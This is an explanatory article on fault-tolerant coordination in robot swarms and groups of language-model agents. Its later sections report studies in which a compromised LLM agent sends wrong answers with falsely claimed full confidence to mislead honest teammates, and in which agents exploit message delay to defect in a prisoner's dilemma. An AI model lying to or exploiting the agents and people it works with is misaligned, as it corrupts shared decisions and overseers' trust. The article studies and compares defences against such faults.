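Suppose agent 7 reports a drifting boat. The boat moves at no more than 1 metre per second, and the agents can see boats up to 100 metres away. Thirty seconds later, agent 5 is 50 metres from the reported position and sees nothing. The boat could have drifted at most 30 metres, so it would be within 80 metres of agent 5 and still visible. The report must therefore be false. After a minute, the boat could be 110 metres away and out of sight, so agent 5 would no longer have grounds to accuse agent 7. Reports delayed by the ridge may therefore be too old to disprove.

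Accusations must also reach every honest robot eventually, even if any F robots refuse to pass them on. If the links are fixed, splitting the network must require removing at least F + 1 robots. Wardega and colleagues put the number at 2F + 1 for W-MSR, the averaging rule that discards extreme values, although W-MSR can stall even in a network that meets this requirement. For the survey team to withstand two liars, at least three pairs of agents, with no agent in common, would have to meet across the ridge from time to time. If only agents 4 and 5 met there, either could block every accusation from the other side.

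When some accusations don't get through, robots may have different blocklists. A robot still blocks every liar if the accusations it has received satisfy Hall's condition, but the honest robots it blocks may differ from those its teammates block. If it has received too few accusations, it keeps trusting some of the liars.

In a simulation, 200 honest robots tracked a target while 100 compromised ones broadcast false sightings. Within about 400 time steps, every honest robot had blocked all 100 and the swarm followed the target with almost no error. W-MSR failed with F set to 100, because the robots had too few neighbours for news of the target to spread. With F set to 15, some robots followed the target, but the false sightings continued to have an influence.

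The blocklist lets a single trusted witness inform the whole swarm, whereas W-MSR needs at least F + 1. But compromised robots can do harm until enough accusations have spread. In a test of clock synchronisation, 45 compromised robots pushed honest robots' clocks forward by up to 1,000 time steps before the swarm blocked them all.

### Radio signals that expose invented robots

The blocklist protocol relies on a central authority to give each robot an identity before deployment. Otherwise agent 7 could pose as ten more agents and outvote the real ones, which is known as a Sybil attack. In *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (2017), Gil, Kumar and colleagues cite a 2002 proof by John Douceur that such attacks are always possible in practical distributed networks without a central authority. Issuing and checking cryptographic keys is also difficult when robots come and go, so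 they looked for evidence of fake agents in the radio signals.

A robot that lies about its identity in a message still can't fully control the directions from which its signal reaches a receiver. Part of the signal might arrive directly at 40°, while another part bounces off a wall and arrives at 60°. The strength of the signal from each direction forms a fingerprint. If agent 7 invents ten agents and transmits for all of them from one antenna, their signals have similar fingerprints, which don't match the ten positions the invented agents claim. Measuring a fingerprint normally requires a bulky set of antennas. Gil and colleagues instead had the receiving robot move, for example by spinning on the spot, and combine several readings from an ordinary Wi-Fi card.

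The receiver uses the fingerprints to give each sender a trust value between 0 and 1. Gil and colleagues proved that the expected value is close to 1 for a real sender and close to 0 for a fake one, within limits that depend on noise. They tested the method indoors with two flying robots that served ten ground robots, and it detected 96% of the fake senders. When the flying robots had to position themselves close to the robots they served, they ended up an average of 3 centimetres from the best positions, even though more than 75% of the apparent ground robots were fake.

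A majority vote would have failed in that test, but trust values can work because each robot relies on its own measurements. Repeating the measurements also reduces errors. If a single measurement identifies a sender correctly 80% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of 15 measurements is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. In principle, honest agents that could identify one another this way could reach agreement even as a minority, as long as their messages to each other didn't have to pass through compromised agents.

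However, a fingerprint is only evidence of where a message came from. If agent 7 falsely reports dry ground under its own name and from its real position, it will still get a high trust value. Gil and colleagues also assumed that the flying robots were honest and only the robots they served might be hostile.

Other researchers question how dependable the radio evidence is. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) argues that a robot with one antenna can't capture enough detail to detect attacks reliably in changing conditions. It proposes fitting robots with small tags that reflect radio signals, producing a pattern that depends on the sender's path. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) notes that noise makes any guarantee from radio signals probabilistic, and relies on digital signatures instead. If an attacker copies an existing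 agent many times, all the copies carry the same signature, so the other agents can treat them as one.

### Making false reports expensive

To catch a robot that sends false reports under its own identity, a swarm has to examine what it reports. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), robots had to deposit tokens with each report and lost them if the report looked wrong. The robots keep their accounts on a blockchain, a shared ledger made up of blocks of entries. Each block contains a code calculated from the block before it, so changing an old entry would invalidate every later block. Every robot holds a copy of the ledger and runs the same program, called a smart contract, on it.

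The robots crossed a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. Each robot deposited 40 tokens to submit an estimate. Once the contract had received as many estimates as there were robots, it discarded those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averaged the rest. Robots whose estimates it accepted got their deposits back and split the deposits of the rejected robots. For example, if the contract accepted 13 of 16 estimates, the three rejected robots lost 120 tokens in total and each of the other 13 gained about nine.

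Every robot also received a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that all of them could take part at first. By block 64, a robot had received seven payments, or 140 tokens, which was enough to submit only three estimates if the contract rejected them all. The payment at block 1,024 would take more than four hours to arrive, even if the robots produced blocks at the maximum rate of one every 15 seconds.

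In the hardest test, 9 of 24 robots always reported that there were no white tiles. If the other 15 had been perfectly accurate, a plain average of all 24 reports would have been 15.6%, which is 9.4 percentage points below the true share. With the token economy, the median error stayed below 2.2 points, both in five runs with real robots and in 20 simulated runs.

The contract can also penalize honest robots, because it scores a report by its distance from the swarm's estimate. In one simulated run, two honest robots earned substantially fewer tokens than other honest robots because they sent inaccurate estimates before they had seen much of the floor. In the valley, agent 6 would lose its deposit for correctly reporting a sudden rise that no teammate had measured.

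*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also used tokens to weight votes. Twelve robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark while up to four of them attacked the process. A decision required deposits of more than two-thirds of the tokens available for it. A higher threshold would have let attackers holding a third of the tokens block every decision by not voting, while a lower one would have let them form a majority of the votes cast before enough honest robots had taken part.

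The swarm reached no wrong agreements in 200 trials with real robots. In longer simulations, four attackers gained control in 5 of 400 trials. The design can tolerate at most four attackers among twelve robots, so at that limit, an honest robot's mistake could be enough to make it fail.

The system also penalises robots that don't vote, since a compromised robot can obstruct the group by staying silent. After each agreement, the contract can create new tokens for the robots in the majority, which shrinks the share held by robots that didn't take part. But a robot may be silent because its wheels have jammed or a ridge blocks its signal. If agent 5 alone lost contact, the other six could go on making decisions, and agent 5 would return with less influence even though it had done nothing wrong.

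Some attackers could slow agreement without giving false information, by parking in front of the landmark and forming a wall that kept other robots away. The contract could reduce the weight of these attackers' votes, but it had no way to physically remove them.

### What happens to the ledger when a swarm splits

During a partition, each side can add its own blocks after the last one they share. The ledger then forks into two competing versions. In these swarms, approved robots take turns producing blocks. A block scores 2 if the robot whose turn it is produces it and 1 if another robot does. When the two sides regain contact, they keep the version with the higher total score.

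Suppose the seven agents split just before agent 3's turn. Agents 1 to 4 add four blocks. Agents 3 and 4 produce the first two on their turns, so the group scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. Agents 5, 6 and 7 add three blocks. Agent 5 produces the last one on its turn, so this group scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. When the groups meet, agents 5, 6 and 7 drop their three blocks and adopt the other group's four.

*Toychain* (Pacheco, Strobel and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple blockchain for swarm research in which entries missing from the winning version go back into a queue, and a robot can add them to a later block. A depth reading therefore survives, but a decision based on the dropped blocks may not. If the contract had excluded agent 7 on the far side of the ridge, agent 7 would be a member again until the team reprocessed the evidence.

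On a ledger that can fork, agents may act on a block that the team later drops. Raft, the majority-based protocol for keeping identical logs, avoids this because agents act only on entries that a majority of the whole team has stored. The ledger's scoring rule also does not depend on which side is honest. Strobel and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit a partition to gain a relative majority. For example, if two of the seven agents were liars and ended up in a group of three, they would be the majority of that group.

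### Ledgers that can branch and rejoin

Some ledgers can keep entries from both sides of a network split because they don't force them into a single chain. In *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems*, Keramat, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2022) describe an earlier design of this kind, SwarmDAG, by Jason Tran and colleagues. It combines a branching record with a system for managing membership. Keramat and colleagues, who were presenting a rival design, criticise SwarmDAG as vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

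Their own system uses IOTA, a ledger in which each new entry refers to two earlier ones. Branches that grow separately during a partition can merge when contact returns. Smart contracts still need their entries in a definite order, so they run on separate chains, each maintained by a committee of robots. Each group that might lose contact stores its members' reports on its own chain. When it reconnects, it transfers the reports to a main chain that combines them.

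Keramat and colleagues compared this with Ethereum, the type of blockchain that Strobel's robots used, at mapping a maze. They drove one physical robot through the maze four times to represent four robots, one with a false wall in its map and another out of contact. Both systems rejected the false map. The IOTA version covered 95.5% of the area and the Ethereum version 82.2%, because Ethereum dropped the map from the robot that had been out of contact. The test was small, and returning the dropped map to a queue, as *Toychain* does, might have narrowed the gap.

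To tolerate f compromised robots, the system needs at least 3f + 1 robots on the committee of each group that might be cut off, and at least 3f + 1 robots to map each cell. A group of three behind the ridge couldn't tolerate even one compromised robot, and to tolerate two, all seven agents would have to survey every cell. A committee can add blocks only while at least two-thirds of its members are in contact, so the designer has to predict how the team might split. An unexpected split could leave a committee with too few members on either side to add blocks.

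### Swarms that new robots can join

Strobel's token economy assumed a swarm with a fixed number of members. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, let robots join during the mission and let members vote to remove others. They used the same task of estimating the share of white tiles, with these rules:

1. A new robot can submit estimates immediately, but it can't vote until it has submitted a set number of valid ones.
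2. Voting begins once at least half the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, have proposed it.
3. Each eligible robot submits a list of the robots it suspects.
4. After five more blocks, the contract removes every robot that appears on at least half the lists and has at least five votes.
5. Two or three new robots join for each one removed.

Honest robots first looked for three or more nearly identical estimates, which they treated as a sign of collusion. If they found none, they suspected robots whose estimates were unusually far from the average. Liars instead voted against robots close to the average, which were likely to be honest.

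Crude liars always reported 0% white tiles. Subtle liars reported 9 percentage points below the swarm's average, with a little random variation. Zakir and colleagues chose 9 points to stay just inside the 10-point limit they attribute to the older token economy, although Strobel and colleagues give the limit as 20. The subtle liars got past the older filter and gradually lowered the estimate.

The researchers compared a probation period of one valid estimate with one of ten. In all three experiments, the swarm with the longer probation removed a similar or larger share of the liars and a smaller share of the honest robots. When the swarm started with four liars among twelve robots, subtle liars were harder to detect than crude ones, and the swarm wrongly removed more honest robots when the liars were subtle.

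In another experiment, the swarm began with twelve honest robots, and every newcomer was a liar. With the longer probation, liars at one point made up as much as 80% of the swarm, but their share fell below a third by the end. With the shorter probation, newcomers soon began voting out honest robots, and liars at one point made up as much as 100% of the swarm. Only the original robots could produce blocks, so removing them could also stall the ledger and prevent further votes from taking effect.

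The researchers admitted no new liars during the last 15 minutes of each one-hour run, which helped the swarm recover. It might not have recovered if liars had kept arriving. The rule for admitting robots limits how quickly an attacker can add false identities but doesn't check that each newcomer is a separate robot. Every honest robot that the liars vote out also makes room for more liars.

### When honest robots look like liars

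Zakir and colleagues made the task harder by placing the white tiles in two corners. Robots that spent most of their time there overestimated the share of white tiles and robots that stayed elsewhere underestimated it, so some honest robots looked like outliers. As the robots' estimates later converged, the rule against collusion could flag honest robots for agreeing too closely.

The survey team could make the same mistake. If the water is deep behind the ridge, agents 5, 6 and 7 may report nearly identical depths that differ greatly from those on the other side. Under the collusion rule, the other four agents would suspect all three. The team could reduce this risk by comparing only measurements of the same cell taken at about the same time, but agents would then have to revisit cells instead of surveying new ones.

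During the split, neither side could remove anyone, because the voting rules require at least five votes for removal. This prevents the other four agents from removing agents 5, 6 and 7, but it also means that an agent that really was lying would stay in the group until contact returned.

### Identity, membership and evidence

The methods differ in what the designer must set up before the mission and what the robots must be able to check during it.

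| Method | Identity | Membership | What robots must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | A central authority issues keys | Fixed | Whether a report is certainly false |
| Radio fingerprints | The signal helps to distinguish senders | The robots being served may change | Where a signal comes from |
| Token economy | Robots register at the start | Fixed | Whether an estimate is close to the swarm's |
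| IOTA committees | Robots register before mapping | Designers anticipate which groups may split off | Whether maps of the same area agree |
| Voting on members | The contract limits how many robots join | Open | Whether a robot's recent estimates look suspicious |

The survey team's operator can issue keys to all seven drones before take-off, so the team doesn't need radio fingerprints or rules for newcomers. The blocklist would work best for claims that a second visit can disprove, such as a report of a failed dam. It would work less well for water depths, because an honest reading may be out of date by the time another agent checks it.

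A drone can also be faulty only briefly, for example if its camera fogs up for ten minutes. The blocklist protocol treats each robot as either honest or compromised for the whole mission, so the team might ignore the drone long after its camera clears. In *Swarm Oracle*, a robot that recovers can regain its influence by making useful reports, but a liar can also use this rule to rebuild its reputation before lying again.

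## Do groups of language-model agents fail in the same ways?

The servers and robots in most of these studies followed fixed rules. If a language model made each drone's decisions, the ridge would still block messages, but the drone might also misjudge the messages it received. Researchers can test whether the network contributes to a group's failures by altering its links while keeping the same model, and whether the model's judgment contributes by altering the model or its instructions while keeping the same links.

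### Assigned tasks and chosen tasks

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents twenty small programming jobs, each a single function in its own file. Every agent in a team ran the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). In some runs, a program assigned all the jobs before the start. In others, the agents claimed jobs from a shared list. The researchers measured speedup, the time one agent needed divided by the time the team needed.

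Even a perfectly coordinated team can't always be much faster, because some jobs have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the highest possible speedup for *s* workers as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where *p* is the share of the work that they can do at the same time. For five agents, the limit is about 3.6 when *p* is 0.9 and only about 1.2 when *p* is 0.2.

Teams with assigned jobs had a median speedup of 1.36 over one agent working alone. Self-organised teams had a median of 0.88, so they typically took longer than the single agent. They failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for the assigned teams.

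The self-organised agents edited the same files in the same round, replaced files that teammates had written earlier, and tried to write functions that relied on others not yet written. In one run, all three agents claimed the same number-formatting job in the first round because they replied to the same list at the same time and couldn't see each other's claims. One planned to use two decimal places and another three. Drones running an ordinary program would clash in the same way if each took the first free cell on the map.

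The shared folder had a lock that stopped an agent from editing a file while another agent held it. Agents still overwrote each other's work, presumably because the lock didn't make an agent read the latest version before replacing it.

Some of the waste came more from the models' habits. In one run, 45% of replies achieved nothing, and many of them congratulated a teammate or offered help that nobody needed. In another, an agent announced 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked, whereas an ordinary program would have waited without sending messages.

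The comparison probably understates the disadvantage of self-organisation. The researchers repeated runs that hit the time limit, which took 91 retries, and left out those that never finished. All of these were self-organised. On the other hand, the assigned teams had an unusually good plan, because the program had information about which jobs depended on each other and gave each chain of dependent jobs to one agent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language model acting as leader would assign jobs equally well.

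Self-organised teams did have an advantage when one agent was slow. With assigned jobs, the slowest agent in a round typically took 2.64 seconds longer than the average, compared with 1.42 seconds in self-organised teams. Faster agents in those teams could take unclaimed jobs that would otherwise have waited for a slow teammate. The time saved was too small to make up for the conflicts. If a drone disappeared behind the ridge for an hour, the freedom to take over its cells would matter much more.

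### Failing to agree over a perfect network

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of agents whose messages were never late or lost. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of those numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

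An ordinary program could solve this problem in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. But in 600 runs with no lying agents, the language-model agents reached a valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. In most failed runs the agents ran out of time, which is called a loss of liveness in distributed computing. Few groups stopped on an invalid result.

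The theorem of Fischer and colleagues can't explain these stalls, because this game had no delays or crashes. But the agents' instructions affected the results. All the agents were honest, yet when the prompt said that malicious agents might be present, those using the larger of the two models reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs. When it said that all agents were honest, the rate rose to 75.4% and the agents took about half as long to agree. W-MSR can stall for a similar reason when its designer sets F too high.

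Both models were small. Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), succeeded in 67.4% of runs, while the 8-billion-parameter version succeeded in 15.8%. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, in a similar game. Fifteen honest agents agreed in 60–90% of runs, depending on the settings, with ten runs for each. This doesn't show that the smaller model is better at agreeing, because its agents only had to hold the same number at the end, whereas those of Berdoz and colleagues had to choose one of the starting numbers and vote to stop.

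### Larger networks and harder tasks

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five classic problems from distributed computing. Agents could message only their neighbours, but they had enough rounds for information to cross the network when a task required it. On networks of 4 to 16 agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash always succeeded at the task in which every agent had to choose the same value, 0 or 1.

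The agents found it harder to choose differently from their neighbours. When linked agents had to join different groups, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 62% of cases. Dividing cells among drones is closer to this task than to choosing a common value. In the transcripts, some agents agreed on a method too late to carry it out, while others followed their own method without telling anyone. Agents also tended to believe their neighbours, even when a neighbour was wrong about the shape of the network. They sometimes helped by pointing out conflicts between other agents' choices.

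With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success on all five tasks fell to nearly zero in networks of 100 agents. The scoring accounts for some of this decline, because a run counted as solved only if the whole network's answer was correct. If each agent independently had a 3% chance of making a mistake that made the run fail, a group of four would succeed in 89% of runs and a group of 100 in only 5%, even though the individual agents were equally good at coordinating in both groups.

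### A stronger model on a clustered network

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside six older open models. Thirty-six agents, half preferring red and half preferring blue, had 50 rounds to agree on one colour. Each agent could see only its neighbours' choices. If they succeeded, each agent received £0.20 for its preferred colour or £0.15 for the other. If they failed, none received anything.

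Sol's agents agreed in 129 of 180 games. In the same six combinations of network and messaging, the open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080. Sol's success depended heavily on the shape of the network:

| Network | Agreements in 30 games without messages | Agreements in 30 games with messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few hubs with many links | 28 | 30 |
| Local clusters with shortcuts between them | 23 | 30 |
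| Nine tight groups of four, joined in a ring | 0 | 18 |

Sol's agents usually followed the majority of their neighbours. This works well until a tightly connected group settles on one colour. Each member then sees mostly that colour, so it has no reason to change, even if the rest of the network has chosen the other colour. A fixed program that followed the majority could get stuck in the same way, as W-MSR does when two groups have too few links between them.

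Messages helped Sol's agents because they described the network beyond each agent's immediate neighbours. In one game, an agent passed on a report of a larger blue group further away and suggested that its own red group switch together, which an agent following a simple majority rule wouldn't do. The open models gained nothing from messages to neighbours, although agents running two of those models reached agreement in nearly every game when each message went to the whole network.

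### Lost, late and incomplete messages

Unlike these agreement tests, the experiments in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interfered with messages. They included more than 29,000 runs with three models, in which agents carried out office, web and programming tasks. At chosen moments, the researchers removed a message, delayed it past its deadline, cut out part of it, changed its content or replaced it with an old one.

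The simplest workflow was a chain in which a planner sent a request to a worker, whose findings went through a verifier to a final decision-maker. A second workflow replaced the planner, verifier and decision-maker with a supervisor. A third added a direct line from the worker to the decision-maker to the simple chain. When a fault occurred, the workflow with the direct line succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the simple chain and 3.2% for the workflow with a supervisor.

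The extra line raised success by 66.5 percentage points when the worker's finished report was lost on its way to the verifier. It made almost no difference when the original request was lost, because the worker had produced no report to send.

This advantage came partly from the experiment's design, because the main tests never damaged the copy on the direct line. In a follow-up test with faults on every path, all 18 runs failed. Two radio channels across the same ridge would therefore offer little protection if the ridge blocked both.

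Agents also usually recovered from a missing observation when they received more data later. In one set of 110 runs on administrative tasks, the researchers removed an observation that the agent needed. The agent later received another table of data in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without later data failed. A drone that loses a depth reading can similarly measure the cell again if it is still nearby.

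Missing messages were easier to notice than incomplete ones. Failures always gave an immediate warning when the worker's report was missing or too late, but 76.2% of failures from incomplete messages gave none. In one run, the verifier accepted a report that lacked three required pieces of evidence. An ordinary program could have checked for that evidence, though it would struggle to detect errors in a complete report.

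The final answer in that run was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was missing. These failure rates therefore don't measure how often the answers were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also introduced faults into the network the agents used. Lost packets, a reset connection and a temporary partition could all appear to the agents as the same timeout. No agent accepted text altered by packet corruption, presumably because ordinary network software caught the damage. Such software does not protect against changes in a message's meaning, so that requires a separate safeguard.

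### Exploiting a slow reply

Nishimoto and colleagues tested delay in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. Two agents chose whether to cooperate or defect every second for a minute. Each agent earned 3 points if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, and 5 if it defected while the other cooperated. Each choice took between 0 and 20 seconds to take effect and reach the other agent. The agents knew about the delay, and their only instruction was to maximise their own reward.

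Cooperation fell when the delay was 5 or 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 or 20. When there was no delay, opponents soon retaliated against an agent that defected, but a moderate delay let the agent profit for several seconds first. One agent took its opponent's lack of retaliation as a sign of patience, although the response may not have arrived yet. Retaliation, once it arrived, often set off another round of exploitation. With longer delays, each response took so long that these cycles of exploitation and retaliation became less common.

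The recovery may be partly due to the length of the game. With a 20-second delay, retaliation takes at least 40 seconds to affect the agent that defected first, and the game lasts one minute. The researchers also ran only ten trials for each delay, with one set of personality traits.

A simple program reproduced the pattern. It usually copied its opponent's last move but sometimes chose for itself, and then it was more likely to defect when the delay was longer. The fall and recovery can therefore happen without a language model. But they require agents that put their own reward first, so drones with a shared goal would have less reason to behave this way than vehicles belonging to rival companies.

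Delay can also grow as it passes through a team. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) reports tests that delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together. The mean amplification was 59.2, but the median was only 6.6, so a few very slow runs account for much of the mean. Run length also varies by chance, which makes the effect of a single delay hard to measure. In a simpler two-agent workflow, the mean amplification was about 1.3.

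### How errors spread through a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. All had the same computing budget. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The operator would get roughly the same result if the drones worked out of contact all day and nobody checked their reports against each other. Decentralised teams debated their answers, centralised teams had a coordinator that checked them, and hybrid teams did both.

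| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The amplification of 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that these teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed. The other teams failed about as often as single agents. Kim and colleagues also found that error amplification didn't significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of the teams.

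The averages combine very different results across tasks. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions at the same time. They scored 50.3% lower on planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before. These results support using teams for work that divides easily, as does Amdahl's law.

A coordinator doesn't always contain errors. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors quickly reached most of a team that had a central hub or many links, and built up more slowly in decentralised teams. The study describes the early spread with a formula from the mathematics of epidemics. An error initially grows if

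β·ρ(A) > δ,

where β is how easily it passes along a link, δ is how quickly agents recover from it, and ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing which agents are linked. For seven agents, ρ(A) is 6 if everyone is linked to everyone else and about 1.8 if they form a line. More links therefore help an error spread, just as they help a correct report.

The two studies probably found different results because a coordinator can either check messages or just pass them on. It protects the whole team if it catches a false depth reading, but it can mislead every agent at once if it accepts the reading. Agents in *AgentsNet* tended to trust the messages they received, which suggests that designers shouldn't assume a language model will check them.

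### Changing the links or changing the model

Zhou and colleagues compared both remedies on the same faults. Switching to the workflow with the direct line rescued 19.3–27.0% of failed runs, compared with only 0.2–4.5% for switching to another model. In the colour game, by contrast, the choice of model could decide the result. When agents on the network with hubs could message their neighbours, the open models failed in all 180 games and Sol succeeded in all 30. A better model helps when agents have the information they need but use it badly, though it can't recover a report that never reached them.

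Impossibility results carry over well to language-model agents because these results depend on which messages arrive. Guarantees carry over less easily because they assume that agents follow the protocol, and a prompt that asks for cooperation doesn't ensure this. Raft, for example, is safe only if no agent votes twice in the same term. A designer can have an ordinary program cast and count the votes, and let the language model decide only what to propose. The guarantee then doesn't depend on the model's judgment, although the proposal may still be bad.

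There seems to be no published test in which a group of language-model agents splits, both parts keep working, and they later reunite. The closest is the *AgentRoom* experiment, in which pairs of agents wrote code in separate folders and then combined it. But those agents didn't lose contact unexpectedly, and neither agent in a pair had to decide whether it could act for both. Agents 5, 6 and 7, behind the ridge, might wrongly conclude that three votes are enough to redirect the whole team. No experiment has measured how often a language model makes that mistake.

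## Do defences against compromised members work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent can read a teammate's answer and judge whether it makes sense, which an averaging rule can't do. If agent 7 reports dry ground and attaches a photograph of a flooded road, agent 5 can look at the photograph and disagree. Researchers have tried to use this ability to defend against compromised members. Their methods differ in whether they rely on the judgment of the sender, a separate panel or the receiver.

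### Trusting the most confident agent

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance). Each agent answers a question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. It then adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour's confidence is higher than its own. Finally, the group selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

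In the simpler version, each agent states its confidence along with its answer. In the other, a small program reads the language model's internal activity and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The researchers trained this program on answers they had already marked right or wrong.

CP-WBFT reportedly works even when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. When all seven were linked to one another, the version that reads internal activity raised the share of correct answers from 14.3% to 100% on maths problems and on questions about whether a request was safe to answer. The initial 14.3% is one in seven, so only the good agent was right at first, and the other six then copied it. In a chain, accuracy reached only 42.9%, or three in seven, presumably because only the good agent's two neighbours could copy it.

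Classical protocols that must withstand any behaviour can tolerate only two faulty agents out of seven. But the six faulty agents in these tests ran a weaker model, followed the protocol and didn't falsify their confidence. The tests also used only ten questions per task, chosen to separate the stronger model from the weaker one.

Stated confidence was less reliable even when no agents lied. Among fully linked agents, it raised accuracy on the safety questions only from 25.7% to 30.0%. It raised accuracy on the maths problems from 70% to 90%, but for accuracy to start at 70%, the six "faulty" agents must already have been right at least 65% of the time.

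### One agent that claims to be certain

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested whether relying on agents' stated confidence works when one agent actually lies. One test used seven agents, all linked to one another. Four ran GPT-5, two ran the weaker GPT-4o, and the seventh sent answers to unrelated questions while always claiming a confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, average accuracy under CP-WBFT fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. These averages include the liar, which was always wrong; among the six honest agents, accuracy fell from about 80% to 17%.

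As the protocol required, the honest agents adopted the answer of the neighbour that reported the highest confidence, but that neighbour was lying about its confidence.

Both studies' results can be true because they tested different kinds of fault. When confidence scores are honest, one good agent can correct six weak ones, since the best answer tends to have the highest score. Choosing the answer with the highest score also lets one liar mislead six good agents. Reading a model's internal activity would stop the model from inventing a score, but a trusted program would have to do the reading on every agent and deliver the result. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled agent 7 could make it send any score.

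### Scores from a panel

Some earlier systems let a leader propose an answer for the others to vote on. A compromised leader wastes a round, and a mediocre proposal can pass even if another agent has a better answer. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, remove the leader in a design called DecentLLMs:

1. Worker agents answer the question without communicating with each other.
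2. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it invents facts or contains faulty logic.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them using the geometric median.
4. Each evaluator returns the answer with the highest combined score to the user.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to a set of points. When answers are scored on one criterion, it is the ordinary median. Suppose five honest evaluators score an answer 78, 80, 84, 88 and 90 out of 100, while two compromised ones give it 0. The average is 60, but the median is 80. As long as most evaluators are honest, the others can shift the result only by a limited amount.

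DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 for a system whose leader needed two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one whose leader needed a majority. The comparison favours DecentLLMs because the researchers didn't run the rival systems, but assumed that the leader would always propose the lowest-ranked answer that could still win the vote.

In an example with one question, eight honest evaluators kept a compromised worker's answer from winning against up to six compromised evaluators, but not against seven. The honest evaluators also made mistakes. One wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, ahead of two right answers with 80.4 and 55.6. The median limits the effect of dishonest scores, but it doesn't help if most honest evaluators misjudge an answer.

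DecentLLMs also assumes that every message arrives within a known time, which the ridge prevents. A panel formed behind the ridge could also have a dishonest majority.

### Letting each receiver judge

Lee and colleagues designed a method, Self-Anchored Consensus, that needs neither a panel nor the sender's own confidence. The designer chooses F, the number of unreliable neighbours that each agent should tolerate. Each agent then does the following:

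1. It answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer by working through the problem again and comparing.
4. Among the answers that score below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

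The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds. The method resembles W-MSR, except that it discards the answers that look least correct instead of the most extreme numbers.

Suppose the agents are comparing photographs to find the most deeply flooded cell. Agent 5 chooses cell 12 and scores its answer 0.7. It gives agent 4's answer 0.8, agent 6's 0.5 and agent 7's 0.1. With F set to 2, it drops the answers from agents 6 and 7 and reconsiders its own in light of agent 4's. Agent 7 gains nothing by claiming to be certain, because agent 5 ignores such claims.

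On the same commonsense task where CP-WBFT collapsed, average accuracy under Self-Anchored Consensus started and ended at 69.5%. Lee and colleagues also compared the methods on other tasks. These are the results for seven fully linked agents:

| Task and strongest model | Liars | CP-WBFT, before and after | Self-Anchored Consensus, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 1 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
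| 100 maths problems, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Five commonsense benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | 1 | 46.7% → 34.7% | 46.9% → 48.9% |
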